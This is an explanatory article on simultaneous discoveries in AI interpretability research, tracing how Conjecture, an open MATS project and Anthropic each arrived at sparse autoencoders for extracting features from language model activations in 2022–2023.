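# Simultaneous discoveries in interpretability and alignment research, 2022–2025

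## What counts as a simultaneous discovery, and why they are common

A simultaneous discovery is a result that two or more people or teams reach independently at about the same time. Well-known examples include calculus (Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz), natural selection (Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace) and the telephone (Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray). Several times between 2022 and 2025, separate teams studying the inner workings and safety of AI language models published nearly the same method or finding within months, and in some cases days, of each other. Publication dates alone are not enough to establish how independent the teams were, and that affects whether one team's effort was wasted, whether either team rushed, and whether the second added anything.

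### Language models and the research on them

A language model is a program that predicts text. It splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these lists, one layer after another. GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that interpretability researchers have often studied, has twelve layers and uses 768 numbers for each token. Each layer takes a token's list x, computes a change f(x), partly from the lists for earlier tokens, and outputs x + f(x). After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for each token that might come next.

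The residual stream is the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. A ten-token sentence therefore gives GPT-2 small ten activations at each layer of the residual stream, each a point in a 768-dimensional space.

Training produces these computations by adjusting the model's parameters, which number in the billions for a large model, until its predictions improve. Developers can later fine-tune the model by training it a little further on a narrower set of examples. Hardly anyone can say what a given parameter does, even though anyone with the model's files can inspect them all. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the model works. They look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents, and try to work out how the layers compute with them.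 They usually take features to be directions in the space of activations. Alignment researchers try to make models do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do something else. The two fields overlap a good deal, because looking inside a model may reveal a fault that doesn't show in its answers, and because altering activations is one way to change behaviour.

### Singletons and multiples

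The standard vocabulary comes from the American sociologist Robert K. Merton. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) used "multiples" as shorthand for independent multiple discoveries, including both simultaneous ones and those in which a scientist unknowingly repeats what someone else found years before. A singleton is a discovery that only one person or team has made. Merton (1961) argued in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* that multiples are the normal case. In a passage that the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, he called singletons "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" and proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, even those that look like singletons.

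One of Merton's reasons was Henry Cavendish's unpublished work, much of which other scientists later rediscovered. Another was that researchers worry so much about priority because they expect a rival to make the same discovery. This suggests that many singletons would have been multiples if the first announcement had not stopped others from finishing. The historian Brooke considers this one of Merton's more plausible arguments. But it makes the thesis very hard to test, since any discovery that only one person made can be explained as a multiple that others did not have time to complete. Ione (2026) reports critics' related complaints that the theory does not account for singletons and that, on close inspection, some discoveries fit the pattern of multiples much more easily than others.

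The sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas compiled the best-known list of multiples in 1922, before Merton's work on the subject. Merton describes it as "some 150 cases". Bikard, an innovation scholar writing in the business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge, gives the exact count as 148 and adds that critics attacked the list for being vague about what made two discoveries the same. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber later picked out 264 multiples for close study. Of the 36 from before 1700, 92% led to strenuous conflict over who had been first. The share was 72% in the eighteenth century, 74% in the first half of the nineteenth, 59% in the second half, and 33% in the first half of the twentieth. Merton tentatively attributed the overall decline to scientists realising, as their numbers grew, that somebody else was probably working on the same thing.

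We can't estimate how common multiples are from either the list of 148 cases or the list of 264, because nobody compiled a matching list of singletons.

### The Poisson model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price, in 1963, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in 1978, approached multiples through the Poisson distribution, which describes how often an event occurs when there are many independent chances of it and each chance is small. Suppose that a hundred teams might reach a certain idea in a given period and that each has a 1% chance. The expected number of teams that reach it, m, is then 1. The probability that exactly k teams reach it is close to

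e^−m · m^k / k!

so the probability that no team does is e^−m, and the probability that exactly one does is m·e^−m. An idea that nobody reaches is not a discovery, so it drops out of the count. Among the ideas that at least one team reaches, the share reached at least twice is

(1 − e^−m − m·e^−m) / (1 − e^−m)

| Mean number of teams, m | Nobody reaches the idea | Exactly one team | Two or more teams | Share of discoveries made at least twice |
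|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% | 69% |

The model predicts that multiples are common without assuming genius or an idea whose time has come. With m = 1, more than two in five discoveries are multiples, yet the column for ideas that nobody reaches shows that the field misses over a third of the ideas within its grasp. A high rate of duplication therefore doesn't prove that discovery was inevitable. Merton recognized this difficulty, though in different terms, when he noted that historians know which scientists succeeded but usually don't know how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

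Among other simplifications, the model assumes that every team finishes, whereas in practice many teams stop once another team publishes the result first. If teams finish at an average rate of r a month, and each abandons the problem when it hears of the first result, a second discovery occurs only if another team finishes in the w months before the news arrives. The probability of that is 1 − e^(−rw). With one finisher every six months on average and a gap of one month, it is 15%. If the problem becomes popular and the rate rises to one finisher every two months, it is 39%. A team with a nearly complete draft will often publish anyway, which has the same effect as a longer gap.

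A second weakness is that the records are incomplete. Lists of multiples leave out discoveries made by only one team, particularly minor ones that historians don't record, and this makes duplication look more common than it is. The lists also leave out cases where a second team never published its draft, which has the opposite effect.

The model also assumes that the teams work independently. Lipton (2011), in *Busses come in threes, why do proofs come in twos*, makes this assumption explicit for mathematics. He treats each proof of a theorem as an arrival, measures time from when researchers first conceive of the theorem, and supposes that they work in isolation. The assumption was more accurate before e-mail, and language, culture or the Cold War separated several of the pairs he had in mind. It fits poorly in a field where researchers read the same preprints in the same week. When one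 paper prompts several teams to start at once, their results cluster in time, and there will be more multiples than the formula predicts for the same average number of teams.

### How often it happens

Studies that measure simultaneous discovery as a share of all research find much lower rates than Merton's thesis suggests. Clancy reviews them in *How common is independent discovery*. Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966 and found that 63% had been scooped at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy doubles this figure, assuming the average respondent was halfway through their project, and estimates a risk of about 2.5% per project. Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where researchers deposit finished protein models in a confidential database before publishing, so even teams that are scooped leave a record. They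 found that 2.9% of proteins involved more than one team. Painter and colleagues traced 3,488 new technical terms in evolutionary medicine and found that 5.6% were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this figure is too high because it can include two papers by the same author. The rate for patents is far lower, at around 0.02% of applications.

In the Poisson formula, a share of 2.9% corresponds to an m of about 0.06. If that were typical, most ideas would have no second researcher ready to discover them. Clancy calculates that if the risk of being scooped is 2–3% a year and nothing else changes, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else publishes a given idea in the following twenty years.

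These figures are averages over ordinary papers, and the number of people pursuing an idea varies enormously. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and uncommon for the rest. That seems the right way to reconcile the surveys with Merton, whose examples came largely from famous discoveries by famous scientists. Multiples cluster where a problem is well known, the tools are available and many people want the answer. For such problems, m may well be 1 or 2, whatever its value for the average paper.

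Shared reading matters as well as shared interest. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of the First World War, which delayed enemy journals by more than a year and largely ended conferences between the two sides. Citations to recent work from the other camp fell by 85% relative to the pre-war pattern, and the topics on which the two camps published drifted further apart each year until the war ended. This drift among scientists who had stopped reading each other's work suggests that many simultaneous discoveries are partly due to a common source.

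### Four questions about independence

Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and four questions help to fix the degree for any pair of papers.

1. Did both teams draw on a common source, such as an earlier paper, a public proposal or a known conjecture? Reference lists are the first place to look.
2. Did they have contact before publication, through talks, drafts or conversation? Acknowledgements often record this.
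3. Did they share people or code? Author lists and public code repositories will usually tell.
4. Did they coordinate the release? Signs of this are matching dates and papers that cite each other from the first version.

Darwin and Wallace are a good test case. Both had read Thomas Malthus on population, so they had a common source, but they had no co-author in common. They corresponded, and in June 1858 Darwin received a letter in which Wallace set out the theory. Darwin's friends Charles Lyell and Joseph Hooker then coordinated the release by having extracts from both men's work presented together at the Linnean Society on 1 July 1858. An unpublished essay of 1844 shows that Darwin had the idea fourteen years before the letter came, although the 1858 dates alone might suggest that he got it from Wallace.

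The answers affect how strongly a second result confirms the first. Merton observed that multiples help to confirm a discovery, but conceded that scientists have occasionally made the same error independently. Shared code makes a shared error more likely, because a bug in it will affect both papers. A coordinated release is only weak evidence against independence if the teams first made contact after each had its result.

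Even researchers may not know whether they had a common source. Merton discusses cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a forgotten memory for a new idea. He gives the example of the statistician W. Allen Wallis, who with his co-author numbered the tables in their 1956 textbook by the page on which each appeared. An economist wrote to him that Dunlap and Kurtz had done the same in a 1932 handbook. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly on a shelf in his office, and that he could not recall opening it but could not rule it out. A team's statement that it worked independently is good evidence about whether it had contact with another team or used its code, but weaker evidence about what its members had once read.

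### Fixing dates and finding pairs

Most machine learning papers appear first as preprints on arXiv, a public server that records when authors submitted each version and keeps the old versions available. A result is dated by the first version that contains it, since authors sometimes add a claim in a revision. Posts on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much alignment work first appears, show a posting date, but their authors can edit the text later. Laboratories' own web pages are a weaker record because some give only a month and a laboratory can change a page without notice. A copy in the Internet Archive may be the best evidence of what such a page contained on a given day.

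These are all publication dates, and the teams may have had the idea in a different order. Other fields have had ways to find out. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first to invent, and held a formal proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. Machine learning has nothing comparable. Two papers on sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting activations into features, came out in September and October 2023, but finding out which team began first would require code histories, earlier posts or the teams' own accounts.

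Bikard's *Idea twins* (2020) offers a systematic way to find simultaneous discoveries. If later authors repeatedly cite the same two papers side by side within one parenthesis, they are probably treating both as sources for a single finding. Clancy reports that an algorithm built on this idea identified 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The paired papers also had similar texts, appeared close together in time, and were often printed back to back in the same journal issue. Bikard is interested in such pairs for much the same reason that medical researchers are interested in human twins. Because both papers contain the same idea, one can ask why one becomes famous and the other does not.

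The method counts a pair of papers only if each has at least five citations and at least three papers that cite both are available in full text, so the number of pairs is a poor guide to how common simultaneous discoveries are. R&D World describes a newer technique that assigns each paper two positions in the citation network, one based on the research it builds on and the other on the research it inspires. Its developers argue that the widely used CD index, which is based on whether papers citing a work also cite that work's references, is unreliable for detecting simultaneous discoveries because it covers only a paper's immediate neighbours in the network.

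Neither kind of citation method works well for interpretability yet. Many of the field's results are recent, and some exist only as forum posts or laboratory web pages, which citation databases cover unevenly. Lists of multiples in the field are mostly compiled by hand from pairs that somebody happened to notice. Like Ogburn and Thomas's list, they can be used to study how simultaneous discoveries come about, but not to estimate how often they occur.

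## September 2022 to August 2023: two teams turn to sparse autoencoders

Both teams in the first case started from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published it with a colleague from Harvard on 14 September 2022. They wanted to explain why individual neurons in a language model are so hard to interpret. A neuron is a single entry in the list of numbers that a layer computes. Neurons that respond to only one feature, such as French text or the name of a city, seem to be rare in language models. Many respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

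One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network can store more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. A space with 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others that overlap with it appear slightly active too. If every feature is rarely active, two overlapping features seldom occur together and the interference does little harm.

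Elhage and colleagues tested this on very small networks. Each input x had n features, and each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed x into a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx, and then reconstructed it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and every feature always active, the network stored the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. A version without the ReLU never stored more than five. The result shows that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

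They cared about superposition because of safety. A complete list of a model's features would help show that the model will never deliberately deceive anyone, but superposition makes such a list hard to produce. They proposed three ways of dealing with it. Developers could train models that have no superposition, which is easy in a toy network but would probably make a large model perform much worse. Researchers could take an ordinary trained model and work out which directions its features occupy. A third option was to combine the two, training a model to have less superposition so that its features are easier to extract. The second way, which they called Approach 2, doesn't affect the model's performance. However, nobody knows how many features to look for, and the computation is enormous. For a large model, they imagined a table of millions of neurons by billions of examples.

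Scientists had worked on the mathematical problem behind Approach 2 for decades, under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field published an influential method in 1996. During the 2010s several groups applied similar methods to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words in a language model. One group, Arora and colleagues, suggested that the embedding of an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its separate meanings. In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual streams of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and recovered many interpretable features. The two teams in this case therefore joined an existing search for sparse features in language models, and both arrived at the same tool for it, the sparse autoencoder, which needs little compute.

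### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) encodes the input as a long list of numbers, most of which are zero, and reconstructs the input from that list. Researchers run a language model on a large amount of text and collect its activations at one layer, without changing the model. The SAE then processes each activation x in two steps.

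1. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W, adds a list of constants b (the bias) and replaces negative numbers with zero: c = ReLU(Wx + b). The result is a list of J coefficients, one for each candidate feature. J is usually larger than the number of entries in x.
2. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by a direction in activation space and adds up the results: x̂ = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_J d_J. The set of directions d₁ to d_J is the dictionary.

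Training adjusts W, b and the dictionary to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_J)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, is the sum of the coefficients, weighted by λ. Counting the active coefficients would be closer to what researchers want, but a count changes in whole steps, so it gives training no gradient to follow. Each direction in the dictionary has a fixed length of one. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by doubling every direction and halving every coefficient.

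An example in two dimensions shows why sparsity matters. Take three features whose directions have length one and lie 120 degrees apart in a plane:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

If the encoder uses the same three directions as the decoder ("tied weights") and has no bias, each coefficient is the dot product of the activation with a direction, or zero if that product is negative. For the activation (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the coefficients are 2, 0 and 0. The reconstruction, 2d₁ = (2, 0), is exact. The ReLU has removed the interference from the other two directions, and the SAE has found three features in two dimensions.

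If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the activation is d₁ + d₂ = (½, √3/2). Its dot products with the three directions are ½, ½ and −1, so the coefficients are ½, ½ and 0, and the reconstruction has the right direction but half the correct length. If all three features are active with equal strength, they cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no method could tell from it that any feature had been active.

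| Active features | Activation | Coefficients | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| d₁ with strength 2 | (2, 0) | 2, 0, 0 | exact |
| d₁ and d₂ with strength 1 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, 0 | half the correct length |
| all three with strength 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | exact, but all three features are lost |

A trained SAE has separate encoder weights and a bias, which can reduce the error on pairs but can't remove it from every pair in this plane. The correct coefficient for d₁ follows one slope when d₁ is paired with d₂ and another when it is paired with d₃, but a single ReLU has only one slope above zero.

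In the same example, the three directions sum to zero, so (2, 0) equals 2d₁ but also 3d₁ + d₂ + d₃ and infinitely many other combinations. The penalty favours the first because its coefficients add up to 2, while those of the second add up to 5. That is the right choice only if features really are sparse. If a language model had all three features active, with strengths 3, 1 and 1, it would produce the same activation, and the SAE would wrongly represent it as 2d₁.

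### The interim report of December 2022

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried Approach 2 within about three months of Anthropic's paper. They published their results on the Alignment Forum in December 2022 as Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so the features an SAE finds can't be checked against them. The researchers therefore made artificial activations from features they chose. They drew 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each data point by combining a few of them, five on average, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained SAEs on the data without using the directions.

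To compare the learned dictionary with the true features, they used a score that they called mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For each true feature f one finds the most similar direction in the dictionary, and then averages over all G true features:

MMCS = (1/G) · Σ_g max_j cos(d_j, f_g)

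If an SAE found two of the three directions in the example above exactly, and its closest match to the third was 60 degrees off, the score would be (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or about 0.83. The order of the dictionary doesn't affect the score. Extra entries don't either, which is a weakness, because an SAE can learn the same feature several times and still score 1.

The SAEs recovered the true features almost completely, to the "slight surprise" of the three researchers. They had thought it quite possible that an SAE would reconstruct the data well from the wrong directions. This happened when the penalty was too low, so a good reconstruction doesn't prove that an SAE has found the right features. But recovery worked over almost a tenfold range of penalties, and with dictionaries one to eight times as large as the number of true features. Conjecture acknowledged some theoretical support for the result,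 including a proof in a textbook by Wright and Ma and work by Whittington and colleagues, who had independently shown earlier in 2022 that autoencoders recover true features under certain constraints.

The toy data were an easy test. Elhage and colleagues cite a result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Recovering a list of n possible features, of which at most k are active, requires a number of dimensions at least proportional to k·log(n/k). With n = 512 and k = 5, that product is about 23, and the toy data had 256 dimensions. This suggests a wide margin, although 23 isn't a threshold, because the result leaves a constant open and assumes that one already knows the directions. Readers of the report also objected that two features per dimension was a very favourable ratio and that real networks probably had much stronger interference, and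 one of the authors agreed.

The results on a real model were unclear. The team trained SAEs on its own six-layer language model with 31 million parameters, using activations from the part of each layer that processes every token separately. Because the model's true features were unknown, the team looked for three signs that had marked the right settings on the toy data: "dead" dictionary entries, which never become active, once the dictionary was too large; a range of penalties over which the loss hardly changed; and close agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since wrong dictionaries could differ in many ways but correct ones should match. On the language model, no dead entries appeared even in the largest dictionaries, the loss had no clear peak, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different features. The team concluded that it couldn't tell whether it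 had found the model's features, and listed possible reasons, such as dictionaries that were too small, too little training and noise in the data.

They published regardless, explaining that they wanted other researchers to be able to build on the toy result in parallel. Publishing work before it was finished was Conjecture's policy at the time. Sharkey later estimated that the post had gained the field "somewhere between 0.1 to 4 counterfactual months of progress".

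He also listed several regrets. Because the team had found no dead dictionary entries, it had suggested, very tentatively, that a model with a 256-dimensional residual stream might hold over 100,000 features. He thought that many readers had made too much of the number. He also regretted that the team had divided the penalty in the loss by the dictionary size, J, so that doubling J halved the penalty on each coefficient. That must explain at least part of the team's finding that larger dictionaries need larger penalties. Sharkey recalled that Logan Smith, who later worked with him, spotted the problem.

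Another fault is that the L1 penalty makes coefficients too small. One commenter gave the example of an SAE with one feature that has to reconstruct the number 2. If its loss is (2 − c)² + c, where c is the coefficient, the best value of c is 1.5.

Later work has weakened the toy result more seriously. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a post from 2024, describes SAEs that learned combinations of the true features instead of the features themselves. This largely persisted even when 75% of the training examples showed a true feature on its own. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports toy experiments in which SAEs limited to too few active features mixed correlated features. Under that limit, an SAE with the correct dictionary reconstructs the data worse than one with a mixed dictionary, so training favours the mixed one. The 2022 report established that SAEs can recover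 true features under favourable conditions, but those conditions may not hold in a language model.

### Contact between Conjecture and Anthropic

Trenton Bricken was the closest link between the two teams. Elhage and colleagues thanked him in *Toy Models of Superposition* for pointing them to related work. They thanked their colleagues at Anthropic separately, which suggests that he hadn't yet joined the company. In December 2022 Conjecture thanked him for comments on the interim report. An appendix to the report builds on a paper that he and others had published that year, which indicated that autoencoders learn sparse features when noise is added to their inputs. By May 2023 he was the first author of Anthropic's account of its work on dictionary learning.

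In the discussion below the report, an Anthropic researcher wrote that the company had recently been working on very similar things, including training autoencoders to find sparse features, and was concentrating on a more robust method and on real data. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) gives some of the history, but no dates. The team had begun by trying a variety of dictionary learning algorithms on tiny networks that classify handwritten digits, which it expected to be easier than language models. It found features that looked like templates for different ways of drawing a digit, but no clear sign that these were the networks' true features. The problem was harder than expected, and the team moved on to language models.

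At Anthropic, Bricken also replicated Conjecture's toy result. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), he and his colleagues announced that they were now focusing on Approach 2, noted that Sharkey's team had investigated it too, and thanked that team for helpful comments. The two teams had therefore advised each other before either had a convincing result on a real model.

Anthropic was still undecided about SAEs. A full dictionary learning method solves a separate optimisation problem to find each activation's coefficients, whereas an SAE computes them in one pass through its encoder. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah thought SAEs had an advantage in finding only true features, but had also found them "more fragile and sensitive to hyperparameters" (settings, such as λ and J, that the researcher must choose). They wanted a method that combined the strengths of both. The team had seen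 that sparse decompositions of activations sometimes suggested simple interpretations, but nothing had persuaded it that the components were the model's real units and not just a convenient way of looking at the model.

Anthropic also proposed its own way to decide how many features to look for. Conjecture had used dead entries, the loss and the agreement between dictionaries. Anthropic suggested measuring how much information it takes to write down both the dictionary and the coefficients. A larger dictionary takes more information, but it allows sparser coefficients, which take less. The team tested this on artificial data in 32 dimensions, using a classical dictionary learning algorithm rather than an SAE. The best trade-off between total information and reconstruction error came when the dictionary had the true number of features. Conjecture's MMCS score, which the team had adopted and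 used as a check, peaked at the same point.

### The work moves into the open

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did a little more work on the project in January and February 2023 and shared the results as slides in *Minor sparse coding update* at the end of April. They made the toy data harder, with eight features per dimension instead of two, and used a much smaller language model, with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions. The plots for the toy data and the language model now looked far more alike. The team suspected that it had trained the earlier SAEs too briefly.

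It estimated that one 64-neuron layer had between 512 and 1,024 features, and that about 600 were easy to label. One was active on the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", another on decimal points in inequalities. The slides also list a random sample of 31 features with rough labels. Sharkey and colleagues marked six of these as polysemantic or possibly so, and one as perhaps broken. Others have labels that join unrelated things, such as "August", "March" and "section". The labels were the researchers' own impressions, and the slides don't compare the features with the neurons themselves, but list that comparison as a next step.

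By this time the authors had left Conjecture, and their code was proprietary, so anybody who wanted to extend the work had to start again. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Smith did so, and on 2 June 2023 they reported reproducing the toy experiments and published their code. Sharkey had answered their questions, and Pierre Peigné, who had worked on faster ways of training SAEs, had supplied some of the data-generation code. Cunningham and Smith mentioned that Bricken and another researcher, Adam Shai, had also replicated the toy result.

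Two more posts followed on 16 June, one on small transformers and one explaining the original report to newcomers. The second post's author pointed out a flaw in the test based on agreement between dictionaries: on the toy data, the dictionary with the highest agreement seemed to have only half the right number of features. If SAEs learn the most common features first, a small dictionary will agree well with a larger one even though it is incomplete. A post on 5 July tentatively claimed more than 600 monosemantic features (features with a single meaning) in a small language model.

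A post on 17 July reported that sparse coding had beaten alternative methods in an automated test of interpretability. OpenAI researchers had introduced the test in May. In it, a language model reads passages that activate a neuron and describes what they have in common. The description scores highly if a model can use it to predict the neuron's activity on other passages. Cunningham and Smith had said in June that they would use the test to check whether SAE features were easier to interpret than neurons. The July post made the comparison that was missing from the April slides, and did so without relying on researchers to judge their own features.

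The project grew out of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. Sharkey supervised it and is an author of the resulting paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024). The team first released the paper in September 2023 and presented it at a conference in 2024. Anthropic's paper followed in October 2023.

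### How independent were the teams?

The two teams had a common source, Anthropic's paper, and both acknowledged it. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge wrote that its results and "strategic picture" had inspired their work, and they took up a problem named in it. The paper had also prepared much of the field for this kind of work. Even before publication, researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI had reproduced some of its experiments from an early draft, using their own code. So it is unsurprising that two teams then tried sparse coding on neural networks. After December 2022, the interim report became a second common source.

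The two teams were also in contact from early on. Bricken read the interim report before its release, Sharkey's team later advised Anthropic's, and Anthropic added an account of Conjecture's experiments to the web page of *Toy Models of Superposition*. The page is still dated September 2022, although the account describes later work.

The overlap in people and code is smaller. The two 2023 papers share no authors in the lists above, but Bricken commented on one team's draft and worked for the other, and Sharkey connects Conjecture's report to the open project. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so Bricken, Shai, and Cunningham and Smith had to reproduce the toy result from its description. A simple programming error is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The replications are weaker evidence about language models, because they used the same kind of artificial data. If real features aren't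 sparse, or don't correspond to fixed directions, none of these experiments would have detected it.

Up to August 2023, Conjecture and the open group posted results every few weeks or months, while Anthropic published short notes and kept working towards a larger study. There is no sign of a coordinated release in this period.

Neither team, therefore, independently discovered the idea of applying sparse coding to activations. It is less clear whether they chose SAEs independently. Conjecture published the method first, but the comment from Anthropic's researcher suggests that colleagues there had reached it, or something close to it, on their own. Sharkey's estimate of at most four months gained fits this, since it implies that someone else would soon have found the method. Anthropic's published accounts don't settle the question because they don't give the date when it first trained an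 autoencoder on a model's activations.

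## September and October 2023: two sparse autoencoder papers compared

Cunningham and colleagues, from the open project, posted their paper on arXiv on 15 September 2023, and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) on 4 October. Both teams trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a language model's activations and found the SAEs' features easier to interpret than the individual entries of those activations. Cunningham and colleagues used two small public models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, and worked mostly on the residual stream. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a one-layer model that they had trained for the purpose, and used far more data to train their SAEs.

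The teams also studied different parts of the model. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and contains the layer's neurons. Bricken and colleagues decomposed the activity of the 512 neurons in their model's MLP.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
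| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | two one-layer models with different random starting points |
| Part studied | mainly the residual stream (512 or 1,024 numbers per token) | MLP activations (512 neurons) |
| Activations used to train an SAE | 5–50 million | 8 billion |
| Dictionary size | half to eight times the size of the activation; twice in the main comparison | 512 to 131,072 features; mainly 4,096 |
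| Encoder and decoder weights | tied | separate |
| Scoring of interpretability | GPT-4 describes a feature, GPT-3.5 predicts its activity | a human rater; Claude predicts activity and favoured next tokens |
| Causal tests | swapping features between two sentences; removing single features | removing single features; holding one at a high value |

A co-author of the September paper described the differences in a forum post, *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023). According to the post, Anthropic's model had about 200,000 parameters and the Pythia models had 19 million and 300 million, not counting the parameters that convert tokens to numbers and back. The Pythia models were roughly 100 and 1,500 times larger, but Anthropic trained its SAEs on at least 160 times as many activations.

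### Automated scores and a patching test on Pythia

Cunningham and colleagues scored their features with OpenAI's automated test. They measured each feature's activity on 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each, and GPT-4 wrote a description of the feature from five of the fragments on which it was most active. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activity, token by token, on ten other fragments, five with high activity and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

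The paper lists the first five features of one dictionary in the order they were stored, which is arbitrary. They scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the second, with the negative score, as actions performed by a subject or object, and the third as the letter W and words beginning with it. Even a good dictionary evidently contained features that couldn't be interpreted with this test.

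The comparison used 150 features from each method. The alternatives to the SAE were the individual entries of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA picks directions at right angles to each other along which the activations vary most, and ICA picks directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. In the early layers of Pythia-70M, the SAE features scored far higher than any of these. But ICA did about as well in layer 4 (the layers are numbered from 0 to 5), and in the last layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives.

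Cunningham and colleagues offered two explanations for the low scores in later layers. SAEs may work less well there, or the test may be flawed, because features near the end of a model are often easiest to understand from their effect on the output, which GPT-4 wasn't shown. As evidence, they described a feature in the last layer that raises the probability of a closing bracket and makes sense once one looks at the output. We can't tell from one example how many of the low scores have that cause.

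They also checked whether the scoring had favoured SAEs. When they scored features only on random fragments, all the scores fell, but the SAE features stayed ahead, especially in the early layers. Another possible bias was that a PCA direction is active on about half of all inputs, whereas an SAE feature is active on few. When they limited PCA and ICA to as many active directions per token as the SAE used, the gap narrowed only slightly. ICA remained at a disadvantage because it ran so slowly that the team used only about 4 million activations for it.

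The other main experiment tested whether SAE features isolate a particular behaviour. In indirect object identification, the model completes a sentence in which, for example, Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to somebody. The answer should be Bob. A second sentence has Vanessa in Bob's place. Cunningham and colleagues tried to make the model answer the first sentence as if it had read the second, by changing as few features as possible:

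1. Run the model on the Vanessa sentence and record each feature's coefficient, c̄ⱼ, at every token in one layer.
2. Run the model on the Bob sentence up to the same layer and record the coefficients cⱼ.
3. Choose a set F of features, replace each activation x with x′ = x + Σ_{j∈F} (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ)dⱼ, and run the remaining layers.
4. Compare the model's predictions with those for the Vanessa sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

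An existing search algorithm ranked the features on 50 such examples, so that adding the next feature to F usually brought the predictions closer to the target. In layer 11 of Pythia-410M, SAE features reached a given divergence with fewer and smaller changes than PCA. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, so the penalty seems to matter. But an SAE doesn't reconstruct activations exactly, so some divergence remained however many features the team swapped, and more remained with sparser dictionaries. Swapping every PCA component reproduces the target activation in full, so the SAE's advantage is that it removes most of the divergence with few changes.

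Cunningham and colleagues also measured the missing information by replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstruction. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among, rose from 25 to 40, so the SAE had lost a good deal of information that the later layers needed.

The results on MLP activations were mixed. Many features were more interpretable than neurons, but a large number of dictionary entries were dead. In one dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half of the features were active often enough to score. The team planned to restart dead entries during training in future work, which Bricken and colleagues had already done.

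### Eight billion activations from one layer

By October Anthropic had tried all three approaches from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Bricken and colleagues explained why they had given up on Approach 1, training models without superposition. When they ruled out superposition by forcing a model's neurons to activate one at a time, many neurons still had several meanings.

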